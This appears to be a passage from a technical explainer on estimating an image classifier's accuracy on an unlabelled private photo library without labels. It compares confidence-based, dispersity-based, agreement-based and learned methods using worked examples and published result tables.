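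Nobody can calculate p(x) for real photographs, so testers group images by something simpler. One version that Garg and colleagues tested sorts the images into ten bins by the model's confidence. It assumes that answers with a given confidence are correct as often in the library as in the source data.

The second formula requires the library's class mix, which a tester can estimate from the classifier's predictions. Suppose the classifier labels 90% of teapots and 20% of kettles as "teapot" in the source data, and 55% of the images in the library. If q is the library's share of teapots, then 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.55, so q is 50%. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) addresses the same problem and also assumes that each class looks the same in both collections. A library with a thousand pictures of one dog on one sofa violates that assumption. The paper's method also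 requires the classes to look different, so it could not estimate separate shares for ImageNet's "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

### Average confidence and its correction

The simplest estimate is the classifier's average confidence on the library, which is reliable only if the classifier is calibrated there. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) found average confidence unreliable and proposed using the difference of confidences instead:

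estimated accuracy = source accuracy − (average source confidence − average library confidence)

If a classifier has 80% accuracy and 84% average confidence on the source data, and 73% average confidence on the library, average confidence gives an estimate of 73% for its accuracy on the library. The difference of confidences gives 69%, because it subtracts the 4 points of overconfidence measured on the source data. This assumes that the classifier is equally overconfident on the library, but Hekler and colleagues found that confidence tends to rise relative to accuracy on less familiar photographs. In that case, both estimates would be too high.

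Both methods need meaningful probabilities, which not every model produces. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that, without rescaling, the similarities from CLIP and SigLIP give every class nearly the same probability, even when the prediction is correct. With 1,000 classes, average confidence would then be close to zero, however accurate the model was.

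### Average Thresholded Confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed a method called Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which counts low-confidence answers instead of averaging the confidences. It starts with a score s(x) that is high when the classifier is sure. The tester chooses a threshold t so that the share of source images below it equals the source error, then applies the same threshold to the library:

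share of source images with s(x) < t = source error

estimated library error = share of library photographs with s(x) < t

If source accuracy is 80%, the threshold is set so that 20% of the source images fall below it. If 700 of 2,000 private photographs fall below the same threshold, the estimated error is 35% and the estimated accuracy is 65%.

ATC's estimate is right only when the number of correct answers below the threshold equals the number of wrong answers above it. These numbers are equal on the source data because of how the tester chose the threshold. In the library, if 280 of the 700 low-scoring answers are correct, the estimate is right only if 280 of the 1,300 high-scoring answers are wrong.

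The score can be the confidence itself or the negative entropy, Σ p_k ln p_k, which depends on the probabilities of all the classes. Suppose a classifier gives "teapot" a probability of 0.5 for two photographs. For the first, the other 0.5 goes to "coffeepot", and the negative entropy is −0.69. For the second, the other 0.5 is spread evenly over 500 classes, and the negative entropy is −3.8. Both photographs have a confidence of 0.5, but the second is much more likely to fall below a threshold on negative entropy.

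Garg and colleagues give an idealised case in which ATC is exactly right. In a numerical version of it, the object itself provides evidence for the correct class, with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1. A typical background adds 0.3 to that strength, and a misleading one subtracts 0.3. The classifier is wrong if the total is negative, and its confidence rises with the total's distance from zero.

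The classifier is wrong only on photographs with a misleading background and evidence below 0.3, which make up 30% of the photographs with misleading backgrounds. If 20% of the source backgrounds are misleading, the source error is 6%. The right threshold is a distance of 0.15, because 30% of the photographs with misleading backgrounds (those with evidence between 0.15 and 0.45) also fall below it, and none of the others do. If half of the library's backgrounds are misleading, the error and the share below the threshold both rise to 15%, so the estimate is still correct.

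The estimate becomes inaccurate if the objects themselves become harder to see. If poor light limits the evidence to between 0 and 0.4, the classifier gets 75% of the photographs with misleading backgrounds wrong, but only 62.5% of those photographs fall below the threshold. If half of all the photographs have misleading backgrounds, true accuracy is 62.5%, but ATC estimates 68.8%. ATC can therefore correct for a change in how common difficult photographs are, but not always for a change in how difficult they are.

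### How well the threshold works

The table shows each method's average error, in percentage points, for DenseNet-121 networks in Garg and colleagues' tests. All the methods used temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's scores by a constant chosen on the source data to improve calibration. The first column covers three versions of ImageNetV2 and the drawings of ImageNet-Sketch. The second covers 95 artificially corrupted copies of ImageNet's validation set.

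| Method | ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch | Artificial corruptions | New kinds of man-made object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 6.0 | 8.5 | 29.9 |
| Difference of confidences | 5.8 | 7.9 | 29.3 |
| Reweighting by confidence | 6.5 | 10.1 | 31.5 |
| ATC with confidence | 2.2 | 2.5 | 20.1 |
| ATC with entropy | 0.8 | 4.9 | 18.3 |

An average error of 0.8 points is about what one would expect from labelling 2,000 random photographs, so ATC with entropy did very well on the first group. But that figure is the best of four versions (two scores, each with and without temperature scaling). On artificial corruptions, ATC with entropy did better without scaling, with an error of 2.6 points. The owner of an unlabelled library can't tell which version will do best on it.

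The last column uses 26 broad classes that each combine several ImageNet classes. Within each broad class, the researchers trained networks on some of the narrower classes and tested them on others. A classifier might learn "bag" from backpacks and purses, for example, and then have to recognise mailbags. ATC with entropy was off by 18.3 points in this test and by 6.6 to 11.4 points in three similar tests with other classes. These networks were trained from scratch on part of ImageNet, so the errors may be smaller for a model trained on billions of images. The test is still relevant to photo libraries because they contain many unusual versions of familiar objects.

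Labelled examples of other shifts are of limited help. Garg and colleagues fitted a line relating the difference of confidences to true accuracy on familiar kinds of object, then used it for new kinds. In the test with 26 classes, the fitted line reduced the method's error from 29.9 to 18.1 points, slightly below the 19.4 points for ATC with confidence. In the other three tests, ATC was more accurate even without a fitted line.

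Li and colleagues repeated many of these comparisons in June 2026. ATC with entropy had an average error of 1.5 points on ImageNet's natural shifts, close to the original result. But on natural shifts of CIFAR-10, its error was 12.7 points, compared with the 2.9 that Garg and colleagues measured. Li and colleagues included networks saved at different stages of training, which may explain some of the difference. ATC's accuracy on one classifier is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on another, even when the photographs are similar.

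### How evenly the answers spread over the classes

A classifier that fails on unfamiliar photographs may repeatedly give the same few answers with high confidence. Methods that use confidence alone do not detect this. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 scores, some of which also measure dispersity, or how evenly the answers are spread over the classes.

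Their preferred score, the nuclear norm, comes from a table with one row per photograph and one column per class, filled with the classifier's probabilities. It is the sum of the table's singular values, which measure how much the table varies in each of several independent directions. With n photographs and k classes, dividing the sum by √(min(n, k) × n) keeps it between 0 and 1. Four photographs and two classes are enough to show how it behaves:

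| Classifier's answers | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|
| Certain each time, two photographs in each class | 1.00 |
| Certain each time, all four in the same class | 0.71 |
| Probabilities of 50% and 50% each time | 0.50 |

To convert the nuclear norm into an estimate of accuracy, Deng and colleagues calculated both the norm and the true accuracy on many artificially corrupted copies of labelled images and fitted a line relating the two. A tester would then calculate the norm for the unlabelled library and read the estimated accuracy off the line.

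On corrupted ImageNet images, the line for the nuclear norm had an average R² of 0.98 across five models, compared with 0.86 for ATC and 0.87 for the difference of confidences. Much of the gap came from ConvNeXt, for which ATC's R² was only 0.41. On a second set of corruptions, designed to look more realistic, ATC did slightly better than the nuclear norm (0.985 versus 0.975). These R² figures can't be compared with the errors in percentage points above.

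Deng and colleagues plotted DenseNet's results on six test sets with natural shifts. The points for the nuclear norm were near the line fitted to corrupted images, but those for ATC and the difference of confidences were further from their lines on ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. Deng and colleagues don't give errors in percentage points for these six sets. They also tested whether each score could rank models by accuracy without labels, using 180 ImageNet classifiers and 90 zero-shot models for the ImageNet variants. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship.

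| Test set | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| ObjectNet | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The nuclear norm ranked the models best on average across the study's test sets, largely because it did well on tissue images, heavy noise and collections that include drawings. ATC ranked them equally well on ObjectNet, the test set most like a photo library. A good ranking can help somebody choose a classifier, but it doesn't show whether the chosen one is right 60% or 80% of the time.

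### Using the scores before softmax

Softmax discards the overall level of a classifier's raw scores and keeps only the differences between them, so scores of 3, 1 and 0 for three classes give the same probabilities as 13, 11 and 10. Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues argue in *ALSA* (2025) that the raw scores help predict whether an answer is correct. They also point out that a single confidence threshold treats all classes alike, although a classifier may need more confidence to be reliable on one class than on another.

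Their method places reference points called anchors among the raw scores of the labelled source images. Anchor j has a position a_j, a strength p_j that is positive near correct answers and negative near wrong ones, and a number v_j that controls how quickly its influence fades. For a photograph with raw scores z, the total influence is

Σ p_j × exp(−v_j² × distance(z, a_j)²)

A sigmoid function turns this total into a probability that the answer is correct. ALSA learns the anchors by predicting which source answers are right, and it estimates accuracy by averaging the probabilities over the library. The distance depends only on the direction of the list of scores, so ALSA also discards some information. It treats scores of 3, 1 and 0 the same as scores of 6, 2 and 0, although softmax gives the top answer 84% confidence in the first case and 98% in the second.

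If a photograph is far from every anchor, the total influence is near zero and the sigmoid gives 50%. Liu and colleagues consider this too high for a photograph unlike anything in the source data, so they replace it with the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.1% for 1,000 classes. That can be too low, since a classifier may recognise an object in an unusual photograph. The estimate therefore depends on the cut-off for "far", which the tester has to choose without labels from the library.

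The table gives average errors in percentage points for the main version of ALSA. The first three rows are natural shifts and the last two are artificial corruptions. Liu and colleagues trained the CIFAR networks on data with three times as many images in the largest class as in the smallest.

| Test set | Difference of confidences | ATC | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
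| CIFAR-10.1 (a replication of CIFAR-10) | 4.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Office-31 (from shop pictures to photographs of office objects) | 34.5 | 41.6 | 7.8 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 6.4 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 6.6 |

ATC was more accurate than ALSA on ImageNetV2 and on both sets of corruptions, and the two were equally good on CIFAR-10.1. The result on Office-31 is the most relevant to a photo library, because the classifier was trained on a shop's product pictures and tested on ordinary photographs. ATC's estimate was off by 41.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 33 points across three training runs. The network was small and had few training images, so ATC's error would probably be smaller with a modern classifier. But the test shows that ATC can be almost useless on ordinary photographs of familiar objects, despite its good results on ImageNetV2.

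### Confident mistakes

A photo library often contains many pictures of the same thing, so a single confusion can produce hundreds of confident mistakes. In the ATC example, 280 correct answers below the threshold were balanced by 280 wrong ones above it. If the 1,300 high-scoring photographs include another 200 wrong answers, all of one teapot that the classifier confidently calls a kettle, true accuracy is 55%. ATC still estimates 65%, because the number of photographs below the threshold hasn't changed. Estimates based on average confidence or the difference of confidences would also be too high, because the classifier is confident in these wrong answers.

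More elaborate ways of spotting wrong answers don't reliably solve this. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes flagging CLIP's likely mistakes by comparing each photograph with ImageNet's training images. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, both this method and an earlier detector did worse than CLIP's plain confidence. These photographs may differ too much from the training images for the comparison to help.

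### Libraries dominated by a few classes

Scores that reward evenly spread answers are misleading when the class mix is uneven. Suppose a classifier is certain and correct on all 100 photographs in a two-class collection. Its nuclear norm is 1.00 if there are 50 photographs of each class, but only 0.80 if 98 show dogs and 2 show drills. On an even mix, a score of 0.80 would mean that the classifier was 80% confident in each answer. A tester using a line fitted to evenly mixed images would therefore conclude that this perfect classifier makes many mistakes.

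Deng and colleagues measured this effect by removing images from some classes of the corrupted ImageNet sets. The nuclear norm remained useful when the rarest class had at least 40% as many images as the most common one, but became less reliable below that. In a family's library, that figure could easily be below 1%. Scores based only on dispersity did poorly at every level of imbalance. Average confidence and the difference of confidences tracked accuracy at every level tested, so they are safer than the nuclear norm for such a library, even though they did worse on evenly mixed corruptions.

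Methods that apply the same correction to every class can still go wrong if the classifier is unusually overconfident about the most common class. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) proposes a separate correction for each class the classifier predicts. Suppose a classifier is overconfident by 5 points in general but by 20 points when it answers "Staffordshire bull terrier", and half of its answers for a photo library are that breed. The single correction subtracts 5 points from the average confidence, while the class-specific corrections subtract about 12.5.

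The corrections are noisy when each class has few labelled images. With 50 images and 80% accuracy, the standard error for one class is 5.7 points. These errors largely cancel across a varied library, but not in one where a single breed accounts for half of the answers. The corrections also assume that the dog in the photos is as easy to recognise as the dogs of its breed in the source data.

### Photographs with no valid class

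These methods assume that every photograph has a correct answer in the label space. Deng and colleagues state this assumption, but it doesn't hold for a library with portraits and receipts. ATC doesn't identify such photographs, so if the classifier is confident that a receipt is an envelope, ATC counts the answer as correct.

In the earlier example of a library of 100 photographs, 30 show no listed class, and the classifier was right on 56 of the other 70 when any valid label was accepted. Suppose ATC works perfectly on those 70, so that 56 of them are above the threshold, and that 10 of the remaining 30 are above it too. ATC then estimates accuracy at 66%, but true accuracy is 80% if the 30 photographs are left out and 56% if they count as errors. The estimate would also change if the classifier became more confident about receipts, even if its other answers stayed the same.

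ALSA's rule for unfamiliar photographs comes closer to counting them as errors, but only if their raw scores are far from every anchor. A receipt that the classifier confidently calls an envelope may have scores close to an anchor for correct answers. Removing unfamiliar photographs first would give the estimate a clear meaning again, but a program that removes them will also make mistakes. If it discards difficult teapots along with the receipts, the remaining photographs will be easier to classify than the library's full set of photographs of listed objects.

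The labels used to set the threshold also affect what ATC estimates. SigLIP 2 scored 84.1% on ImageNet's original labels and 87.1% on the labels of Kisel and colleagues, so 15.9% of the source images would fall below the threshold with the original labels and 12.9% with the others. The original labels give a lower accuracy estimate for the same library because ImageNet's labelling mistakes count as classifier errors. If the library's owner would accept any valid label, the tester should set the threshold with source labels that follow the same rule.

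## Estimating accuracy from agreement and from other models

If a classifier confidently labels the same teapot a kettle in 200 photographs, its confidence doesn't reveal the mistake, but a second classifier may reveal it by predicting "teapot". When two classifiers predict different labels for a photograph with one correct label, at least one must be wrong, even if the correct label is unknown. Estimates based on agreement have come within about two percentage points of the true accuracy on several replicated and altered benchmarks. They can be far too high when the classifiers make the same mistakes, which is a particular risk with models trained on similar images from the web.

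### How disagreement relates to error

Suppose two classifiers disagree on 30% of the photographs in a library. Their error rates must add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them is wrong on 15% or more. Disagreement sets no upper limit on the errors, because two classifiers that agree on every photograph could both be wrong every time. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) gives the possible range for classifiers with error rates a and b:

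|a − b| ≤ disagreement ≤ a + b

Two classifiers that are each wrong on 20% of the photographs can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 40% of them. A disagreement shows that at least one classifier is wrong only if each photograph has a single correct label. If a photograph shows a teapot and a toaster, one classifier can answer "teapot" and the other "toaster", and both can be right.

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) found that two networks trained on separate samples disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found nearly the same for two networks trained on the same images with different random seeds. In one of their tests on CIFAR-10, networks with an average error of 33.7% disagreed on 30.7% of the images when only their starting weights differed. When their training images also differed, the average error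 was 33.6% and they disagreed on 34.8% of the images.

Their explanation relies on calibration. When the same network is trained many times, some share of the runs gives each label to a photograph. These shares are calibrated if, for example, labels with a share of 80% are correct 80% of the time. Jiang and colleagues prove that when the shares are calibrated, the expected disagreement between two runs equals the expected error of one.

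An example with two classes illustrates the proof. Consider the photographs that 80% of the runs classify as teapots and 20% as kettles. Two random runs disagree on such a photograph with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. If the shares are calibrated, 80% of these photographs show teapots and 20% show kettles. A random run is wrong on 20% of the teapots and 80% of the kettles, so its error is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%, the same as the disagreement rate.

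Now suppose that in a dimly lit library, only 60% of the photographs that split the runs this way show teapots. The runs still disagree 32% of the time, but their error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44%. The unlabelled photographs don't reveal the difference. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that checking the calibration would require the labels that the method is meant to avoid. Raw disagreement therefore has the same weakness as average confidence, although several networks together are usually better calibrated than one.

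The equality still holds under some shifts. Jiang and colleagues tested it on PACS, a collection of photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error in all but three combinations of training and test style: photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs.

Later comparisons were less favourable. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, estimates from raw disagreement were off by an average of 6.7 points on ImageNetV2 and 9.0 points on satellite images from later years. Li and colleagues measured an average error of 14.9 points across 18 tests, worse than the 12.3 points for average confidence.

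### Agreement on the line

*Agreement-on-the-Line* compares how often models agree on the source images with how often they agree on the shifted ones, and uses the change to estimate how much accuracy they lose. This method does not require disagreement to equal error.

The researchers took hundreds of neural networks and plotted each pair as a point, with the pair's agreement on source images on the horizontal axis and its agreement on shifted images on the vertical axis. They rescaled both axes with the probit transform, as in the plots of accuracy on the line. Across more than 20 shifts, they observed three regularities:

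1. When the models' accuracies lie close to a straight line (an R² of at least 0.95), the agreements between pairs of models do too.
2. The two lines then have almost the same slope and intercept.
3. When the accuracies are only loosely related (an R² of at most 0.75), so are the agreements.

The second regularity makes an estimate possible because a tester can find the agreement line without any labels from the library. This regularity seems to be specific to neural networks. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers often had agreement lines too, but the slopes and intercepts differed from those of their accuracy lines.

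To use the method, the tester runs several models on both collections and fits a and b to all the pairs:

Φ⁻¹(library agreement) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b

and then applies the same line to each model's accuracy:

estimated library accuracy = Φ(a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b)

This version is called ALine-S. For ImageNetV2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. A source accuracy of 80% is 0.842 on the probit scale. The line maps this to 0.544, which converts back to an estimated accuracy of 70.7%. The true accuracy line has a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309, which gives 68.7% for the same source accuracy.

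The table repeats this calculation for the other shifts with published lines. Its last column gives the average error, in percentage points, of a more elaborate version called ALine-D.

| Shifted data | R² of the agreement line | True line at 80% source accuracy | Agreement line at 80% source accuracy | Average error of ALine-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (replication) | 0.997 | 68.9% | 69.7% | 1.11 |
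| CIFAR-10.2 (replication) | 0.996 | 64.0% | 68.4% | 3.93 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 68.7% | 70.7% | 2.06 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.996 | 68.2% | 68.9% | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial snow | 0.974 | 63.8% | 64.8% | 1.32 |
| Later satellite images | 0.995 | 73.8% | 75.2% | 1.30 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.424 | | | 4.95 |
| Tissue images from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.226 | | | 5.47 |

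The researchers report an average error of 2 points or less where the linear relationship holds, but the error is slightly higher on ImageNetV2 and clearly higher on CIFAR-10.2. For a model with 80% source accuracy, the agreement line also overestimates accuracy on all six shifts with a good fit. The owner of a photo library should therefore expect a somewhat optimistic estimate.

*Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) offers one possible theoretical reason. In its simplified setting, the lines for disagreement and error have the same slope but can have different intercepts. On ImageNetV2, the difference in intercepts accounts for about three fifths of the two-point gap at 80%, and the difference in slopes accounts for the rest.

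ALine-S uses a model's agreement with the others only to find the line. ALine-D also uses it to estimate that model's own accuracy. For each pair of models, the average of their two library accuracies, on the probit scale, should be

Φ⁻¹(library agreement) + a × (average Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(source agreement))

Suppose two classifiers are each right on 80% of the source images, agree on 80% of them, and agree on 70% of the library. The bracket is then zero, so the estimate of their library accuracy is 70%. If they had instead agreed on 85% of the source images, the bracket would be negative, and with a slope of 0.972 the estimate would fall to 63.1%.

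Each pair of models gives one such equation, and the tester solves all the equations together by least squares. Two models give one equation with two unknowns, so the method needs at least three models. These can be versions of a single network saved during its training. Using only such versions of one ResNet-50, the researchers estimated accuracy on ImageNetV2 with an average error of 3.6 points.

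ATC, the confidence threshold method, did better on ImageNetV2, with an average error of 1.1 points. But ATC tended to fail on models with low accuracy, while ALine-D worked about equally well on accurate and inaccurate ones. On the tissue images and the wildlife photographs, where the line fits poorly, ATC was off by about 12 points and ALine-D by about 5.

### Whether a straight line is a reliable check

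Most label-free methods give no warning when they fail. *Agreement-on-the-Line* proposes trusting the estimate only if the agreements lie close to a line. A poor fit is a useful warning, as the last two rows of the table show, but a good fit is less informative. On CIFAR-10.2, the agreements lie almost perfectly on a line, but it is the wrong line, and the estimates are off by nearly four points.

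The fit can mislead much more when the models are too alike. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested this with foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to a task. For the image tests, the researchers kept CLIP's image encoder fixed and trained many versions of a final layer. In one group the layers started from different random weights, in another they received the same training images in different orders, and in a third each learned from a different 10% of the images.

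The agreements lay close to a line in all three groups, but the line matched the accuracy line only in the group with different starting weights. In the other two groups, it lay much closer to the diagonal, so the method underestimated the loss of accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average error was 15% of the true accuracy in the group with different starting weights and 36% to 37% in the other two. For a true accuracy of 60%, an error of 15% is 9 percentage points.

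Suppose that ten nearly identical classifiers agree with one another on about 95% of the source images and 94% of a photo library. Because agreement has hardly changed, the method's accuracy estimate for the library will be close to the accuracy on the source images. But if all ten mistake the family's teapot for a kettle, their accuracy falls without lowering their agreement.

Even with different starting weights, the estimates were only moderately accurate. The researchers included only shifts that passed the check, with an R² above 0.95 for the agreements. The table gives the average relative errors on some of these shifts. Office-Home is a collection of everyday objects in four styles, and its "real" part consists of ordinary photographs.

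| Shifted data | ALine-S | ALine-D | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 8.4% | 8.4% | 3.0% |
| Office-Home, real photographs | 10.2% | 12.7% | 27.7% |
| Office-Home, product pictures | 11.8% | 14.6% | 84.2% |
| Corrupted ImageNet images | 14.2% | 15.0% | 15.9% |

Agreement was much safer than ATC on Office-Home, where the style of the images changed, but ATC was again better on ImageNetV2.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* reports that agreement does not reliably predict accuracy for image-text models used zero-shot. Downloading several such models and comparing their answers would be the most convenient way to apply the method to a photo library, but it is unreliable for this reason. Vision models pretrained on different image collections can also lie on different accuracy lines, although the language models in the study shared one despite coming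 from different developers. A library's owner who wants to use the method should therefore train several final layers from different random weights, which takes little compute but requires labelled source images of the right classes.

No check that uses only unlabelled photographs can guarantee an accurate estimate. The proof by Garg and colleagues applies here too, because a different set of correct labels would change the classifiers' accuracies but not how often they agree with each other.

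### Learning from other datasets

Another approach is to find out how a classifier's accuracy changed on other collections and assume that it changes in the same way on the library. Deng and Zheng proposed such a method, AutoEval, in 2021. Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, describe methods of this kind as a regression on whole datasets. The tester gathers many labelled sample sets that differ from the training data to different degrees. For each one, the tester measures the classifier's accuracy and a "shift descriptor", which records how far the classifier's internal representations of the images are from those of its training images. The tester then fits a function g that makes

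Σ (g(descriptor of set j) − accuracy on set j)²

as small as possible. If a classifier's accuracy is 80% on sets at a distance of 0, 70% at a distance of 10 and 60% at a distance of 20, the estimate for an unlabelled library at a distance of 15 is 65%.

The method assumes that collections at the same distance are equally difficult. Libraries of dim kitchen photographs and bright beach photographs could be equally far from ImageNet, but the classifier may do much worse on the kitchen photographs. The sample sets need to include shifts like those in the library being tested, and most testers make these sets by altering existing images.

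AutoEval also needs a new regression for every classifier. Pham and colleagues designed MetaEvaluator, published in May 2026, to avoid this. It is a small neural network that learns from many classifiers how accuracy falls as the images change. The network takes as input the shift descriptor and a context vector, which is a short list of numbers specific to each classifier. To evaluate a new classifier, the tester adjusts only that classifier's context vector, using labelled images from other sources, and then applies the network to the unlabelled target. Building the training data took about two hours and training took about one, after which each new classifier took a minute or two.

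For the training data, the team had an image generator edit about 2.5 million labelled images. The edits changed the lighting, the materials, the camera's behaviour, the background or the circumstances, for example by adding rain or hiding part of the object. On five image classifiers that had played no part in the training, the average errors were:

| Method | Average error in percentage points |
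|---|---|
| MetaEvaluator | 3.8 |
| Average of the classifier's accuracies on the most similar labelled sets | 9.7 |
| AutoEval | 11.8 |
| ATC | 17.5 |

The comparison with the second row is the most informative because that method uses the same shift descriptors, so MetaEvaluator must have learned more than which labelled sets resemble the target. ATC's large error suggests that these shifts were much harder than ImageNetV2.

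MetaEvaluator may not do as well on a photo library. Pham and colleagues report results by classifier, not by type of photograph, so the results don't show how well it works on household pictures. They also used CLIP to remove ambiguous images from the training data, but a camera roll contains many such images. The descriptor compares the target photos with the classifier's training images, so an outsider can't compute it if the developer keeps those images secret.

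### A foundation model as a second opinion

A tester who wants to evaluate one classifier can also compare it with a single model that has much broader training. The simplest version treats the second model's answers as the correct labels and takes the share of matching answers as the classifier's accuracy. The error of this estimate has a simple form:

estimate − true accuracy = share where both give the same wrong answer − share where only the classifier is right

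Suppose the classifier is right on 70% of the photographs and CLIP on 80%, with both right on 62%. Then only the classifier is right on 8%, and both are wrong on 12%. If they give the same wrong answer on 8%, this offsets the 8% that only the classifier gets right, and their agreement rate, which serves as the accuracy estimate, is exactly 70%. If they share a wrong answer on only 2%, the estimate is 64%, and if they share one on all 12%, it is 74%.

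Li and colleagues proposed a more careful version in June 2026, called Fused Reference Alignment Prediction (FRAP). It has three steps:

1. Rescale CLIP's probabilities, which are almost uniform at first, until they resemble the classifier's as closely as possible over the unlabelled photographs.
2. For each photograph, mix the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model.
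3. Multiply the classifier's probability for each class by the mixed probability and add up the results. Count the photograph as an error if this score falls below a threshold, chosen on labelled source images as in ATC.

For example, if the classifier gives "teapot" 90% and "kettle" 10%, and CLIP gives "teapot" 80% and "kettle" 20%, the score is 0.78. If CLIP gives "kettle" 80%, the score falls to 0.56. So when CLIP disagrees, a confident mistake can fall below the threshold, which would never happen if the score used only the classifier's own confidence.

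The table gives average errors in percentage points. COTT is a confidence method based on optimal transport. The last column averages four tests in which each broad class combines several ImageNet classes.

| Method | All 18 tests | ImageNet, natural shifts | Broad classes, natural shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw disagreement | 14.9 | 6.3 | 18.4 |
| ATC with entropy | 8.5 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| COTT | 6.7 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
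| FRAP with SigLIP | 7.3 | 1.2 | 8.2 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 | 2.2 | 5.9 |

FRAP with CLIP had the lowest average error, but it beat COTT by only 0.2 points and was the best method on 6 of the 18 tests. Its clearest successes were on CIFAR-10, where its estimates on natural shifts were off by 2.1 points and ATC's were off by more than 12.

Using the second model's answers directly as labels was much worse, with an average error of 10.3 points for CLIP and 9.2 for SigLIP. But when Li and colleagues replaced the second model with random probabilities, FRAP's average error was 8.1 points, which was still slightly lower than ATC's and only about 1.6 points higher than with CLIP. Most of FRAP's accuracy therefore comes from the classifier's own probabilities and the threshold.

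### Mistakes that models share

Agreement would be much more informative if models made their mistakes independently. *Agreement-on-the-Line* mentions earlier work by Jaffe and colleagues that makes this assumption. For example, if there are two classes and three classifiers have the same accuracy p and err independently, each pair agrees on a share p² + (1 − p)² of the photographs. If that share is 68% and the classifiers do better than chance, p must be 80%.

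If 10% of the photographs in the library fool all three classifiers, and the classifiers err independently on the rest with 80% accuracy, true accuracy falls to 72%. Agreement rises to 71.2%, however, because the classifiers always agree on the photographs that fool them all. A tester who still assumes independence would therefore raise the accuracy estimate to 82.6%.

Volkov and colleagues found that even models as different as GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 share some mistakes. Many current models learned from overlapping collections of web images and captions. If few of those captions mention calabashes, several models may label a calabash as a vase, and adding another model of the same kind will not expose the error.

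ALine-D accounts for shared mistakes only to the extent that they occur on the source images, so it cannot detect when models share more of them on the library. This matters most when one subject dominates the library. If every model mistakes the family's dog for the same wrong breed, the models will all agree on a wrong answer for thousands of photographs.

Photographs that fit none of the listed classes also affect agreement. One classifier may label a receipt an envelope while another labels it a menu, which lowers their agreement, or both may label it an envelope, which raises it. Neither result shows how accurately they classify photographs that do fit a listed class.

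### Ranking models without estimating their accuracy

Choosing between classifiers requires only their order, which a method can get right even if its accuracy estimates are poor. A method can also improve the estimates without improving the order. For example, ALine-S can give better estimates of models' accuracy on the library, but as long as its line slopes upwards, it ranks them in the same order as their source accuracy.

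*STAMP*, published in September 2026, describes a score for ranking models that uses no images from the target collection. For ImageNet classifiers, the researchers drew 2,000 pairs of validation images from the same class and 2,000 pairs from different classes. They measured the squared distance between a classifier's probabilities for the two images in each pair and calculated

STAMP = 1 − (average distance within a class) / (average distance between classes)

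A classifier whose answers change little between two teapots, but a lot between a teapot and a dog, scores close to 1. If the average distance is 0.3 for pictures of the same kind of object and 1.2 for pictures of different kinds, the score is 0.75. The idea is that a classifier that depends on backgrounds or lighting will give different answers for two pictures of the same kind of object, and will also do badly when these conditions change.

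Across 27 ImageNet classifiers, the score's rank correlation with accuracy was 0.984 on ObjectNet and 0.940 on Dollar Street. Ranking the same models by ImageNet accuracy gave 0.902 on Dollar Street. With only 27 models, the 95% interval for the 0.940 runs from 0.87 to 0.97, so the score's advantage could be smaller than it looks. Still, the score seems to add information, because its correlation with Dollar Street accuracy was 0.804 after controlling for ImageNet accuracy. It worked less well for low-income households (0.777) than for high-income ones (0.873).

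The score depends only on the source images, so it ranks classifiers in the same order for a library full of dogs as for one full of kitchen tools. All 27 classifiers had working ImageNet class outputs, so the results don't show whether the score can rank zero-shot image-text models.

The researchers also tested 44 chest X-ray models on data from other hospitals, using pairs of X-rays from the same patient. The average rank correlation was 0.715 for STAMP, 0.380 for ATC and 0.320 for agreement on the line, although the last two had access to the new hospitals' images. Ranking the models by their performance on labelled source X-rays gave a slightly higher correlation, 0.727. STAMP also misplaced three models by 20 places or more on one of the datasets. One of these had unusually stable outputs on the source hospital's repeat X-rays, but that stability did not carry over to the new hospital.

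## Designing a test on a private collection

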